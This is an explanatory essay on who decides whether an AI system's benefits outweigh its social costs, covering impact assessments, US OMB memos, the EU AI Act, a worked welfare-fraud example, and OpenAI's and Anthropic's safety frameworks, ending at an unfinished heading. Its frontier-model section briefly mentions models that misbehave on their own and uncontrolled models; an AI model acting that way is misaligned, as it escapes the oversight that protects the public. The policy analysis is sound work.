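# Who decides whether an AI system's benefits outweigh its social costs

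## The judgment and who can make it

Governments, banks and employers use AI systems to help decide who gets a job interview, who gets a loan and whose benefit claim is checked again. Before such a system goes into use, somebody has to judge whether its benefits outweigh its social costs. Social costs are the harms and burdens that fall on people other than those who build or run the system, including damage to groups and institutions. Sometimes a law specifies who makes the judgment, but often the decision is left to whoever approves the purchase.

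Suppose a city welfare office receives 10,000 applications a year and has enough staff to check 1,000 for fraud. Clerks currently pick those 1,000 at random. A company offers software that scores every application and picks out the 1,000 most suspicious.

The office gains because the same staff catch more fraud. Taxpayers get some money back and the company gets a contract. The harm falls mostly on honest applicants whom the software flags. They wait for their money while a clerk goes through their bank statements, and some of them miss the rent. If the software flags one neighbourhood or ethnic group more often, the group as a whole is harmed. Some people will hear about the checks and never apply, and they won't appear in the office's statistics. Caseworkers may have to defend selections they can't explain.

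Some invented figures show why this is hard. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 applications are fraudulent. Random checks catch about 30 of them and put 970 honest people through a check. Suppose the software catches 120, so that only 880 honest people go through one. That is better on both counts. But suppose also that one district, home to a fifth of all applicants, supplies half of the honest people the software flags. Its honest residents used to face about 194 checks a year and now face 440. The city as a whole is better off, the district is worse off, and no further measurement will tell the office whether that is acceptable. (There are rival tests for weighing such things, and they can give different answers on the same numbers.)

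The company in this example is the developer, which builds and supplies the system and which EU law calls the "provider". The office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people. In Europe the software would probably also count as a high-risk system, meaning one in a category, such as hiring, credit or welfare, to which the main duties of the EU's AI Act apply. Certain deployers of high-risk systems must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they start using them.

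### Five steps

The judgment looks like a single act, but it has five parts:

1. Describing the effects. Somebody writes down what the software will probably do, and to whom.
2. Weighing them. Somebody sets 90 more frauds caught against 246 more checks in one district.
3. Saying yes or no, with the authority to sign or refuse.
4. Checking afterwards. Somebody compares what the software does in use with what the description promised.
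5. Reopening the decision. Somebody with the power to change or stop the system looks at it again, because the checks went badly or because a person it harmed complained.

One manager at the welfare office could do all five, and could do the first three in an afternoon from the sales brochure. Other fields divide the work among several parties. *Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 study by the New York research institute Data & Society, examines how impact assessment works outside computing. In one of its cases, the oil company Anadarko wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on 1,840 acres of federal land in Wyoming. Anadarko hired Big Horn Environmental Consultants, whose fieldworkers recorded the state of the air, soil and water and looked for endangered species and historic remains. The consultants graded the likely damage by severity and compared the plan with a smaller project and with no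 drilling. Anyone could comment on the result. The federal Bureau of Land Management then weighed the damage against energy production and economic activity, and issued the permit.

Sometimes nobody is responsible for a step in the judgment. When the council of Menlo Park, California, had to vote on a large building development in 2016, it commissioned consultants to forecast the effect on the city's budget. Schools, street safety and local jobs were all folded into that one figure. The council weighed the benefits and costs and made the decision, and a resident who thought it had decided badly could only wait for the next election. Nobody was responsible for checking the forecast afterwards, and Data & Society found that cities seldom go back to see whether such forecasts came true.

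Menlo Park also shows how much power lies with whoever describes a system's effects. Whatever the consultants could not turn into dollars had little chance of influencing the vote. With AI systems, the problem is usually that the description covers only errors. Facial recognition can lead police to arrest the wrong person, but it can also scare people away from a demonstration even when it works perfectly. Data & Society calls this problem the "specification dilemma". Likewise, if the welfare software makes people afraid to apply, that is a cost even if every flag is correct.

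### Where impact assessment came from

An impact assessment is a structured account, usually written before use, of what a system may do to people and how its owners will reduce the harm. The approach predates its use for AI. In April 1969 a US Senate committee held a hearing on a bill that offered environmental research and a new advisory council. Witnesses, chiefly the political scientist Lynton Caldwell, urged the senators to add something "action-forcing". The result was a requirement for environmental impact statements, which became law on 1 January 1970 as part of the National Environmental Policy Act. The act was the first federal statute to use the approach, according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, an entry in a sourcebook from the Administrative Conference of the United States.

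Under the Act, the official responsible for a major federal project writes a detailed statement of its environmental effects, any unavoidable harm, the alternatives, and the resources the project would permanently use up. Other agencies comment, and the public can see the documents. Congress amended the requirements for the statement in 2023. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, officials need to cover only "reasonably foreseeable" effects, and their study of alternatives must include the environmental harm of doing nothing.

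In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Of the five steps, the Act regulates the describing and leaves the weighing to the agency. ACUS notes, however, that agencies frequently lose lawsuits over missing or inadequate statements, and that courts then halt the project until the agency has done the work properly.

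Privacy law borrowed the method. Since the E-Government Act of 2002, US federal agencies have had to document how they collect, handle and protect personal information when they launch or change a system, and to publish the result. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies and public bodies to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before risky uses of personal data, but they don't have to publish it.

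That secrecy is one reason why Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, did not simply adopt the DPIA. They wrote their framework for the AI Now Institute, a New York research centre, and modelled it mainly on the environmental statement. It covers public agencies that want to use "automated decision systems". The agency first publishes its own definition of such a system, which should include software that assigns school places but not spell-checkers. It then lists the systems it has or wants, with the purpose, reach and timetable of each, and assesses each one for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities. It also sets out how outside researchers will get access once the system is running, for example within six months. The agency does all this before it commits itself, and the public can comment on it. Anyone who thinks the agency skipped something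 can go to an oversight body or to court. The agency repeats the process after a set period, perhaps two years.

Our welfare office would therefore have to tell residents about the software before buying it, and explain why it would have a "net positive impact" on the communities concerned. That goes further than the environmental Act, because the agency must put the judgment itself in writing and defend it. Outsiders have a real part in describing the effects, checking the assessment and reopening the decision, but the office that wants the software still weighs the benefits against the costs and decides whether to approve it.

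Reisman and colleagues recognised that assessments can miss the most important harm. Federal officials assessed a highway project in Corpus Christi, Texas, without foreseeing that the road would further cut off a historically Black neighbourhood, and residents won a multi-million-dollar settlement. Early notice and public comment are supposed to prevent such failures, but that may be optimistic, since environmental assessments already included public comment and this one still failed.

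The framework was only a proposal, but the European Parliament's research service based its own version on it. Canada has since required federal departments to complete a scored questionnaire, also called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA).

### The institution that fills in the form

Most of these proposals describe at length what an assessment should contain. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, asked what happens to an assessment inside the organisation that has to write it. On this account, impact assessment makes most sense when a project's effects are unknown, its builders could find out but have little reason to, and the public has no other way of learning about them. Algorithms fit that description well. But the builders then have to do the assessing, because only they have the information, and they work in firms that want to avoid liability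 and make a profit. They also have enough discretion to comply on paper and change nothing.

Selbst distinguishes two aims. The first is to make builders think about harm early, while changes are easy to make. Selbst expects this to work only in firms that feel some social obligation beyond compliance. The second is to create a written record of what the builders chose and why, from which regulators and the public can learn. Selbst argues that this can succeed even if many firms cooperate half-heartedly. The second claim is weaker, because a record written with lawyers in mind may contain very little, and Selbst concedes that firms have a reason to be vague when the record will be published.

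The article covers only private firms, and Selbst thought public bodies needed a separate discussion, but its basic point seems to apply to the welfare office too. The office has a backlog and a budget, probably wants to conclude that the software's benefits outweigh its costs, and learned much of what it knows about the software from the company selling it. Metcalf et al. (2021), in a companion paper to the Data & Society study, describe a wider problem in which people dispute what counts as an adequate assessment, when it happens and who answers to whom, and power shapes the outcome.

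### Legitimacy, capture and enforceability

A decision is legitimate to the extent that the people bound by it have good reason to accept the decider's right to make it. New Orleans residents had little such reason when the city's police began using software from the data analysis company Palantir. The company provided it for free under an agreement dated February 2012, and Reisman and colleagues point out that this made the arrangement less visible to the city council than a purchase would have been. Six years later a journalist revealed that the police had been using the software for predictive policing, and within weeks the mayor's office had decided to let the contract lapse. The legitimacy of the arrangement hardly depends on how well the software predicted crime.

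Evidence of legitimacy would be a law or vote that gives the decision-maker the power to decide, advance notice to the people affected, published reasons, and a usable way to object. Surveys of public acceptance also help. A lack of complaints doesn't, because people may not know the system exists, as in New Orleans, where there were few complaints during the six years when hardly anyone knew.

Capture occurs when interests steer a decision that ought to check them. Reisman and colleagues worried that in-house auditors would absorb their clients' incentives, and Selbst doubts that outside firms would do much better, since they need a reputation for being friendly to the companies that pay them. In Wyoming, Anadarko chose and paid the people who described the damage from its own wells. That arrangement made capture possible but doesn't prove it happened. Stronger evidence would be a kinder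 report on the same system when its developer pays, findings that soften between draft and final version, or a later independent check that turns up harms the first assessors should have seen. A low refusal rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers may withdraw hopeless proposals before anyone can refuse them.

Enforcing a rule or a refusal takes detection, authority, and a penalty or a power to stop use. The environmental Act has all three, at least for its paperwork. An opponent notices that a statement is missing and sues, and a judge stops the project. Human rights impact assessments, which companies commission on their own operations, have almost none of this. The company usually decides which findings to act on and whether to publish them. Data & Society uses the term "actor/forum collapse" when the body that should ask the questions is also the one that should answer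 them, and "a toothless forum" when the questioner is separate but can't compel anything.

Fines, withdrawals and court orders are good evidence of enforceability. The share of systems that should have been assessed but never were is just as important and much harder to get, because it can't be worked out from a register of completed assessments and someone has to count the systems themselves.

### The candidates

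Developers can judge their own systems before they sell them. Government departments can score the systems they plan to use, and deployers can assess theirs under EU law. Regulators can permit, restrict or withdraw a system. City councils can vote on it, as some in the United States do for surveillance technology. People affected by a system can take part in the decision. Independent auditors and expert panels can examine the system, and courts can review the judgment afterwards. Most arrangements divide the five steps among several of these groups.

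## How benefits are weighed against social costs

Whoever makes the judgment needs a rule for deciding when a benefit is large enough, and law and policy contain at least four. A net benefit test approves the system if its benefits exceed its social costs. A residual risk test depends on whether the harm that remains after safeguards is tolerable. Proportionality starts from people's rights and limits how far a benefit can justify infringing them. A risk threshold rejects or restricts anything above a set level of danger, however useful it is.

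### Net benefit

US consumer law has a short test for weighing benefits against harm. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order businesses to stop treating consumers unfairly, and in 1994 Congress narrowed the meaning of "unfair" by adding section 5(n) to the FTC Act. Under the U.S. Code (2018), a practice can be unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause "substantial injury" that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is "not outweighed by countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition".

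The FTC can count only benefits to consumers or competition. If a faulty credit model saves an online lender money, the saving doesn't count unless some of it reaches consumers or strengthens competition. The FTC may treat established public policy as evidence but not as the main ground for its decision, and it must still show injury.

In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how the government runs, set a similar test for federal agencies' own AI. Its memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, covered AI with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency had to write down the expected benefit, such as shorter waiting times, with numbers where possible, and show that AI suited the job better than the alternatives. It also had to list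 the risks, the people most affected and the ways the system could fail. If the benefits did "not meaningfully outweigh the risks", the agency should not use the AI. Officials who had not helped develop the system then had to check that the benefits outweighed the risks.

The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025 with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). A month earlier, a coalition led by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2025) had asked the administration to keep the old practices, partly because they made agencies analyse risks relative to benefits. The replacement kept much of the paperwork. An agency must still describe the expected benefit, now in comparison with its existing process, and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. It must add up direct costs and savings, and someone in the agency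 who did not develop the system must review the assessment. If the agency skips these steps, it must still shut the system down.

OMB requires a signature from the person "accepting the risk", and wants agencies to give this power to trained officials at the lowest appropriate level. Someone still sets out the benefits and risks, but no rule in the new list of minimum practices requires agencies to refuse a system whose benefits fail to outweigh its risks.

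Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, stress how much the two memos share. They see two big changes, a more explicit turn to risk regulation and less concern with bias and equity, in a governance approach that otherwise stayed the same. Friedler worked on the 2024 memo while at the White House. They are right about the structure, but losing the pass mark seems to change how benefits are weighed against social costs more than their summary suggests.

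### Residual risk, proportionality and thresholds

The 2024 memo also required agencies to stop using AI whose risks "exceed an acceptable level" when safeguards could not reduce them enough. The 2025 memo has a looser rule, under which agencies must stop using AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible". Developers face a comparable test under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act.

Neither US memo attaches a figure to these phrases, so the official has to decide what is acceptable. People accept risks from heart surgery that they would not accept from a haircut, because surgery does more for them. An official who reasons the same way will tolerate more harm from a more useful system, so in practice the test weighs benefits against harms, even though its wording leaves out benefits.

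Proportionality is a different test, because the person harmed has a right that the decision-maker cannot simply override. Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on rights only if they are "necessary and genuinely meet objectives of general interest", and the limits must leave the essence of the right intact. The decision-maker asks whether the measure serves a legitimate aim and advances it, whether something less intrusive would work, and whether the gain justifies the remaining interference. A system with large benefits can fail because a less intrusive one would work nearly as well. Courts apply the test to governments, and the surveillance ordinance in Oakland, California, includes both a search for less intrusive alternatives and a comparison of benefits and costs.

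Food law has the clearest wording of a threshold that ignores benefits. The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, bars US regulators from treating a food additive as safe if it is "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal", however well the additive preserves food and however small the risk is.

The 2025 memo uses a milder threshold to decide which systems need an assessment. AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on areas such as civil rights, health, or access to housing and credit. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), this single category marks the uses that need heightened diligence. An agency can't avoid it by showing that the system saves money. Thresholds are quick to apply and hard to evade, but they also block or burden some systems that would have done more good than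 harm. Whoever set the threshold probably considered the benefits when doing so.

### The number that decides the case

Take an invented fraud model that flags 500 of a welfare office's 10,000 applicants. Of those 500 people, 100 are committing fraud, and stopping each of them saves €4,000. The other 400 are honest and go through an investigation for nothing. Ignore the clerks' wages and call the cost of one wrongful investigation *c*. Then

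net benefit = 100 × €4,000 − 400 × *c* = €400,000 − 400*c*.

The model's benefits equal its social costs when *c* is €1,000. It produces a net benefit of €200,000 if *c* is €500 and a net loss of €200,000 if *c* is €1,500.

The software's accuracy and savings are the same in all of those results, so whoever sets *c* decides whether the benefits outweigh the costs. *c* is also the hardest number to find. It has to cover late rent, days off work to collect documents, anxiety, and perhaps the loss to a neighbour who hears what happened and never applies. An office that counts only the postage on its letters will set *c* too low and overstate the system's net benefit.

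The office could also act on only some of the model's results, an option the formula leaves out. If 80 of the 100 fraud cases are among the 250 people with the highest scores, the office could investigate only those 250, of whom 170 would be honest.

| Cost of one wrongful investigation | Net benefit, all 500 flags | Net benefit, top 250 only |
|---|---|---|
| €500 | +€200,000 | +€235,000 |
| €1,000 | €0 | +€150,000 |
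| €1,500 | −€200,000 | +€65,000 |

The smaller version does better than the full system in every row, and it still passes at the cost that makes the full system fail. A yes-or-no vote on the full system would not reveal this. A proportionality review would be more likely to, because the smaller version is the less intrusive alternative. However, the smaller version misses 20 more frauds, which costs €80,000, and someone has to decide whether it is still a real substitute.

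The result depends just as much on what the model is compared with. The sums above compare it with doing no checks. If the office currently investigates 500 applicants at random, it should expect to catch about 5 frauds and bother 495 honest people, for a net benefit of €20,000 − 495*c*. The model's net benefit is higher at any value of *c*, so it passes the 2025 memo's comparison with existing processes. It passes the comparison with no checks only if *c* is below €1,000. The worse an office's existing process is, the easier it is for a model to pass the memo's comparison.

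Suppose 300 of the 400 honest people belong to one ethnic group that makes up a fifth of applicants. Then 15% of the group's 2,000 applicants are wrongfully investigated, compared with 1.25% of the other 8,000, which makes members of the group twelve times as likely to be wrongfully investigated. The total is still €400,000 − 400*c*, because the formula includes the number of wrongful investigations but not who undergoes them.

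An analyst can account for the group by giving it its own cost, *g*, which makes the formula €400,000 − 300*g* − 100*c*. The analyst has reason to set *g* higher than *c* if, for example, the same families are wrongly investigated every year, or the pattern teaches a whole community to avoid the office. With *c* at €500, the model's costs exceed its savings once *g* passes about €1,167. But somebody still has to choose *g*. The alternative is a threshold, such as a rule that no group may face more than twice the rate of wrongful investigations that others face. The model would fail that rule at any level of savings.

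Under a residual risk test, the question would instead be whether it is acceptable to put about 4% of honest applicants through a needless investigation. Arithmetic can't settle that, and an official who looks only at the 4% may never learn about the 15%.

### Who has to prove it

Often the best available estimate of *c* is a range, say €500 to €1,500, with the break-even point in the middle. The result then depends on who has to prove the case and what happens if they can't.

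Section 5(n) puts the burden of proof on the FTC, which has "no authority" to call a practice unfair unless it shows that the practice causes injury and that the benefits don't outweigh it. If a similar rule governed the welfare office, a challenger would have to prove that *c* is above €1,000. The challenger couldn't prove this, so the model would stay in use.

OMB's 2024 memo instead required the agency to show the system's benefits before using it, so the office would have to prove that *c* is below €1,000. It couldn't prove this either, so the same evidence would lead to the opposite outcome and the model would stay switched off. The word "meaningfully" raised the bar further. If an agency took it to mean that benefits should be one and a half times the costs, *c* would have to be under about €667.

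I think this choice matters more than the wording of the tests, because benefits and social costs are not equally easy to document.

Estimates of the savings come from past fraud cases, and the company selling the software will readily supply them. Estimating *c*, the harm to people investigated for nothing, requires interviewing those people, which hardly anyone does unless a rule gives them a reason. Placing the burden of proof on the office gives it that reason, while placing it on applicants leaves the most difficult estimate to the people with the least information.

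A strict default delays good systems, and people lose the benefits those systems would have provided in the meantime. Small trials are one way to avoid this. The 2025 memo exempts pilots from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and time, the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies them, and people can opt in or out where possible. Pilots could produce the missing evidence, though an agency could also easily use the exemption to keep running a system that would fail an assessment. Under both memos, the Chief AI Officer can also waive a requirement that would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must publish a summary of each waiver, so outsiders can see how often it waives requirements.

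### Impacts and harms

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that the things recorded on the form are usually not the things that hurt people, although the weighing described above assumes they are. A harm is what happens in somebody's life, while an "impact" is a measurable stand-in that an organisation can record and act on. Environmental assessors estimate the pollutants in a river, but the harm is the illness of the people who drink from it. In the fraud example, "400 wrongful investigations" is an impact, the missed rent is a harm, and *c* is a guess at how the two relate.

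Metcalf and colleagues' starkest case is Facebook in Myanmar. In 2018 the company had a consulting firm, Business for Social Responsibility, assess its effect on human rights there. The firm went through the recognised list of rights and, under the right to security, recorded that Facebook might fail to find and remove accounts that incited violence. About 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled to Bangladesh in a conflict in which critics accused Facebook of playing a key role, but Metcalf and colleagues found that the report never mentioned the refugee crisis. The report did lead Facebook to remove some military accounts.

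Stand-ins can also mislead in the other direction. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses software to help staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The software predicts whether somebody will report the child again and whether the authorities will place the child in foster care. Both are things that agencies do, rather than abuse itself. Virginia Eubanks, whose critique the paper draws on, argues that the model therefore repeats the agencies' bias against poor families. An assessor who used those predictions to measure benefit would be measuring the agency's past behaviour instead of children's safety.

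There is no definitive way to check that a list of impacts is complete, because the check requires a full list of harms, and the way to get one is to do an assessment. Metcalf and colleagues call this the "assessor's regress". They think it ends only when a body with recognised authority, drawing on experts and the people affected, agrees that the list is good enough. This political answer to a seemingly technical question is probably right, but it leaves open what happens when those people disagree.

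Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, add that choosing which impacts to assess is an ethical decision, and that people tend to choose the ones that are easiest to measure. Menlo Park's budget forecast is an example. A system's uses can also change after it is built. Lenders built credit scores to judge borrowers, but landlords and insurers now use them too, so an assessment of the original use would have missed much of the eventual effect. Recording an impact does not reduce it unless somebody has the power and the duty to act.

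### Does filling in a form change anyone's mind?

A little evidence comes from an experiment in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023), run in an 80-minute online class with 38 students who already knew some machine learning. In teams of three or four, students played a machine learning scientist, a product manager and a representative of users. Each team filled in an impact assessment template from Canada, the US government's Chief Information Officers Council or Microsoft. Half the teams assessed a general-purpose video chatbot, and half assessed the same technology as a tool for screening job candidates. The students answered questions before and after the exercise.

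Half of the students changed their answer about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for the product. On a five-point scale, their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, and their average excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. They also raised effects on society that nobody had listed at the start, including job losses.

The template students used influenced which harms concerned them. Five students who used Microsoft's template later named stereotyping as a top concern, and nobody who used another template did. Only the US template had a question about children, and several students who used it worried about them. If a template leaves out a harm, the people filling it in may well leave it out too.

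The study has no group that discussed the product for an hour without a template, so discussion alone might explain the rise in concern, though it poorly explains the differences between templates. The numbers are small, Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests, and the participants were students in a role-play, without real budgets or bosses. The study also doesn't show whether using a template leads to better decisions, since nobody had to approve or reject anything. Johnson and Heidari suspect that concern moved more than excitement because the templates focus on what could go wrong. That is a problem for a net benefit test, which has to weigh benefits as well as costs.

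Some students also found the questions vague, and several using Canada's template couldn't tell how their answers turned into a score. One pointed out that its questions about safeguards were often only about whether a procedure existed, so an in-house procedure of any quality would do.

### The case for counting anyway

Rough estimates are still useful, because an office that refuses to estimate *c*, the cost of a wrongful investigation, still has to approve or reject the fraud model. If it approves the model when the alternative is no checks, it acts as though *c* were below €1,000, and if it rejects the model on cost grounds, it acts as though *c* were higher. Others can object to that assumption more easily if the office writes it down.

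Writing down the costs and benefits also narrows a vague dispute. A tenants' group and a finance director may never agree on whether the software is "fair", but they can argue about whether a month's late rent costs a family €300 or €2,000, and ask some families. Counting also showed that checking 250 people is better than checking 500, and it lets the office work out compensation. At €500 each, the office could pay all 400 honest applicants in full and still be €200,000 ahead, which is a much better answer to them than a favourable total.

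Ignoring an AI system's benefits also harms people, but this harm is harder to see because people rarely complain about a system that was never introduced. The 2025 memo sensibly requires agencies to describe the effects of both using the AI and not using it. Despite their doubts, Watkins and colleagues accept that trade-offs between known impacts and a project's overall benefit to society are unavoidable, and that assessments can give people a basis for choosing between alternatives.

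The critics do undermine the single total. An honest assessment of the fraud model would report the break-even figure of €1,000 and the two rates, 15% and 1.25%, so that readers can see what approval implies. The format of such a report also matters. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) presents a short card that lists a system's benefits and risks and marks which of them fall on the people subject to it, on the organisation using it, and on institutions and the environment. In an experiment, 235 people, including developers, compliance experts and members of the public, received either the card or a full assessment report and wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. The experiment tested how well people argued, so it does not show whether they reached the right answer. Still, a member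 of the public who can argue about *c* is better placed than the applicants in most of these arrangements.

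## Developers judge their own systems

A company that sells fraud-detection software to a welfare office has already decided that the product is good enough to sell. For most AI systems, the developer's part in the judgment ends there, and it does not have to record its reasons. EU law requires developers of high-risk systems to follow a set procedure, most of which they carry out themselves. The companies that build the most capable general models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have written their own rules about when a model is too dangerous to release.

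### High-risk systems in the EU

The developer first decides whether the AI Act's main duties apply to its product. An annex lists the high-risk uses, but Article 6(3) lets a developer conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, point out departures from earlier decisions without replacing human review, or prepare for someone else's assessment. A system that profiles people, which roughly means using their personal data to evaluate them or predict what they will do, never qualifies.

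The fraud software scores individual applicants, so its developer can't use the exemption. The developer of a tool that turns scanned tax returns into text almost certainly can. A third tool might find applications with missing documents and move them to the back of the queue, which its developer could call a narrow procedural task. People with several part-time jobs have the most payslips to find, so they would probably wait longest. The developer would have to study that effect only if it decided the task wasn't narrow.

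A developer that exempts itself must record its reasons, show them to a national regulator on request, and enter the system in an EU database, so that regulators know which files they can ask for. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the registration duty in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The law firm Taylor Wessing reported that the EU's data protection bodies objected that this would undermine accountability and public trust. Parliament and the member states agreed on a compromise on 7 May 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The compromise appears to have kept the registration duty, though this needs checking against the amended Act. It also postponed the high-risk rules, so nobody knows yet how often developers will exempt themselves.

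Under Article 9, a developer that accepts the high-risk label has to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate how serious they are in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. It has to remove what risks it can through design, add controls for the rest, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It also has to test the system against metrics it set beforehand. The remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". Like the US memos, the Act sets no numerical threshold for this. It also doesn't specify who makes the judgment, though in practice the developer does.

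The Act requires developers to reduce risks as far as is technically feasible, but this requirement can't be applied quite literally. In the fraud example from the previous section, flagging 250 people instead of 500 cut wrongful investigations from 400 to 170. Flagging 50 people would cut them further, and flagging nobody would end them. All of these reductions are technically feasible, so the developer has to decide how much usefulness to give up.

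The developer also makes this decision without knowing much about the offices that will buy the software. A wrongly flagged applicant would be inconvenienced in a city that keeps paying people while it checks them, but could lose their home in a city that freezes payments. The developer can warn its customers about freezing payments, but it makes a single judgment of the product's risk for both cities. Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or information, which is fair to the developer but leaves other risks for somebody else to address.

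Finally, the developer certifies its own work under Article 43. For nearly all the listed uses, it checks its quality management system and technical documentation, and confirms that the design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. No outsider has to review the system first. Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need an assessment by an outside body unless the developer has followed recognised technical standards, and AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products. If the developer later modifies the system substantially, it has to repeat the certification.

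European product law has long let manufacturers certify some products themselves. Toy makers check most of their own toys, and this works tolerably well, partly because a parent can see that a wheel has come off. Complaints from parents keep toy makers careful. But a job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool sees an ordinary rejection letter, so the tool's developer may never receive a complaint.

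### Who signs off the most capable models

General models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude have no single use for a developer to assess. Their developers instead publish safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards it would then need and who decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the most explicit account of the last point. Staff run automated tests of a new model's abilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the improvement of AI itself. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for deeper testing. If the group finds that the model crosses the "High" threshold, staff write a second report on the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each one, how well these work, and the risk that remains.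 The group then recommends release, more testing, or stronger safeguards.

The CEO, or somebody the CEO chooses, makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. Leadership appoints the members and chair of an advisory group for limited periods. The group's members are the people best informed about the danger, but they can only advise, and leadership can decide without them because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A committee of the board can review the decision and the board can reverse it, but this checks the CEO only if directors step in.

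Until early 2026, Anthropic's policy gave the equivalent decision to two people, the CEO and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Sharing the decision made it a little harder for one person to approve a model without proper scrutiny, although both worked for the company.

These safety frameworks cover a narrow range of harms. OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties in California and the EU, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident. Biased hiring, false fraud flags and job losses fall outside both definitions unless they reach that scale at once. OpenAI has other policies for lesser harms, but its safety frameworks address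 only a small part of whether a model's benefits outweigh its social costs.

### Deciding that a risk is acceptable

OpenAI wrote the later document partly to follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose "systemic risk", the Code's safety and security chapter requires a signatory to set its own measurable risk tiers in advance, based mainly on what a model can do, and to explain how it uses them. The company then decides whether each risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for what its tests may have missed, and goes ahead only if it judges them all acceptable.

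OpenAI sorts its models into three tiers of cyberattack capability. A model in the lowest tier gives an attacker little more than public sources do, or modest help with known methods. A model in the middle tier can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, and one in the top tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. As a safety margin, OpenAI treats a model as having reached a tier when its tests can't rule this out. If residual risk exceeds the acceptable level, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until it has reduced the risk. It also writes down why the risk is acceptable and what might make that reasoning fail.

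Stating reasons is better than only signing off, because a regulator can later compare the company's reasons with events. Fixing the tiers before testing also makes it harder to change them after seeing the results. But OpenAI's use of "acceptable" is vague, because it gives no figure for how likely a disaster must be before it would withhold a model. The tiers describe abilities, and OpenAI assumes that enough safeguards will make a model in any tier releasable. For harmful manipulation, such as covert election campaigns, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers to watch for problems after release.

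OpenAI opens both documents by saying that its models bring significant benefits, but the advisory group's formal decision does not take benefits into account. It is a test of residual risk, based on the model's abilities, the threat, the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already create. There is a good reason to leave benefits out, because a company that could offset a risk of mass death against cures for cancer could always cite another possible cure to justify a release. But the CEO who accepts the residual risk knows what the release is worth to customers and to the company, and nobody has to record how much weight that gets.

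The framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and assess that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information showing that they are stronger. The Frontier Governance Framework has no such clause.

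The reasoning behind the clause is that one company's safeguards achieve less when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. That's true of help with making bioweapons, if another model freely provides it. It's less true of a model that misbehaves by itself, since a second uncontrolled model adds a second danger. OpenAI must still keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, which stops them from falling all the way to the rival's level. But if every developer adopted the same clause, the most careless one would set the minimum, and the rest could lower their safeguards to just above it.

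Anthropic's position has shifted further. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". The test also excluded benefits. A footnote let the company lower its required safeguards if a rival pulled ahead without equivalent ones, as long as it acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act.

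In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update yet in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI. The old policy committed Anthropic to pausing development when safeguards fell short. The new one, broadly, commits Anthropic to holding back if it has a clear lead and the danger is serious, but does not commit it to stopping alone while others continue. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors".

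One critic in the LessWrong discussion *responsible scaling policy v3* called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". Given the footnote, the old policy was not quite unconditional, but the critic is right that a reader in 2025 would have expected Anthropic to stop. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, careless ones will build the same models anyway. But every developer can make this argument about the others, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

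### What the developer knows

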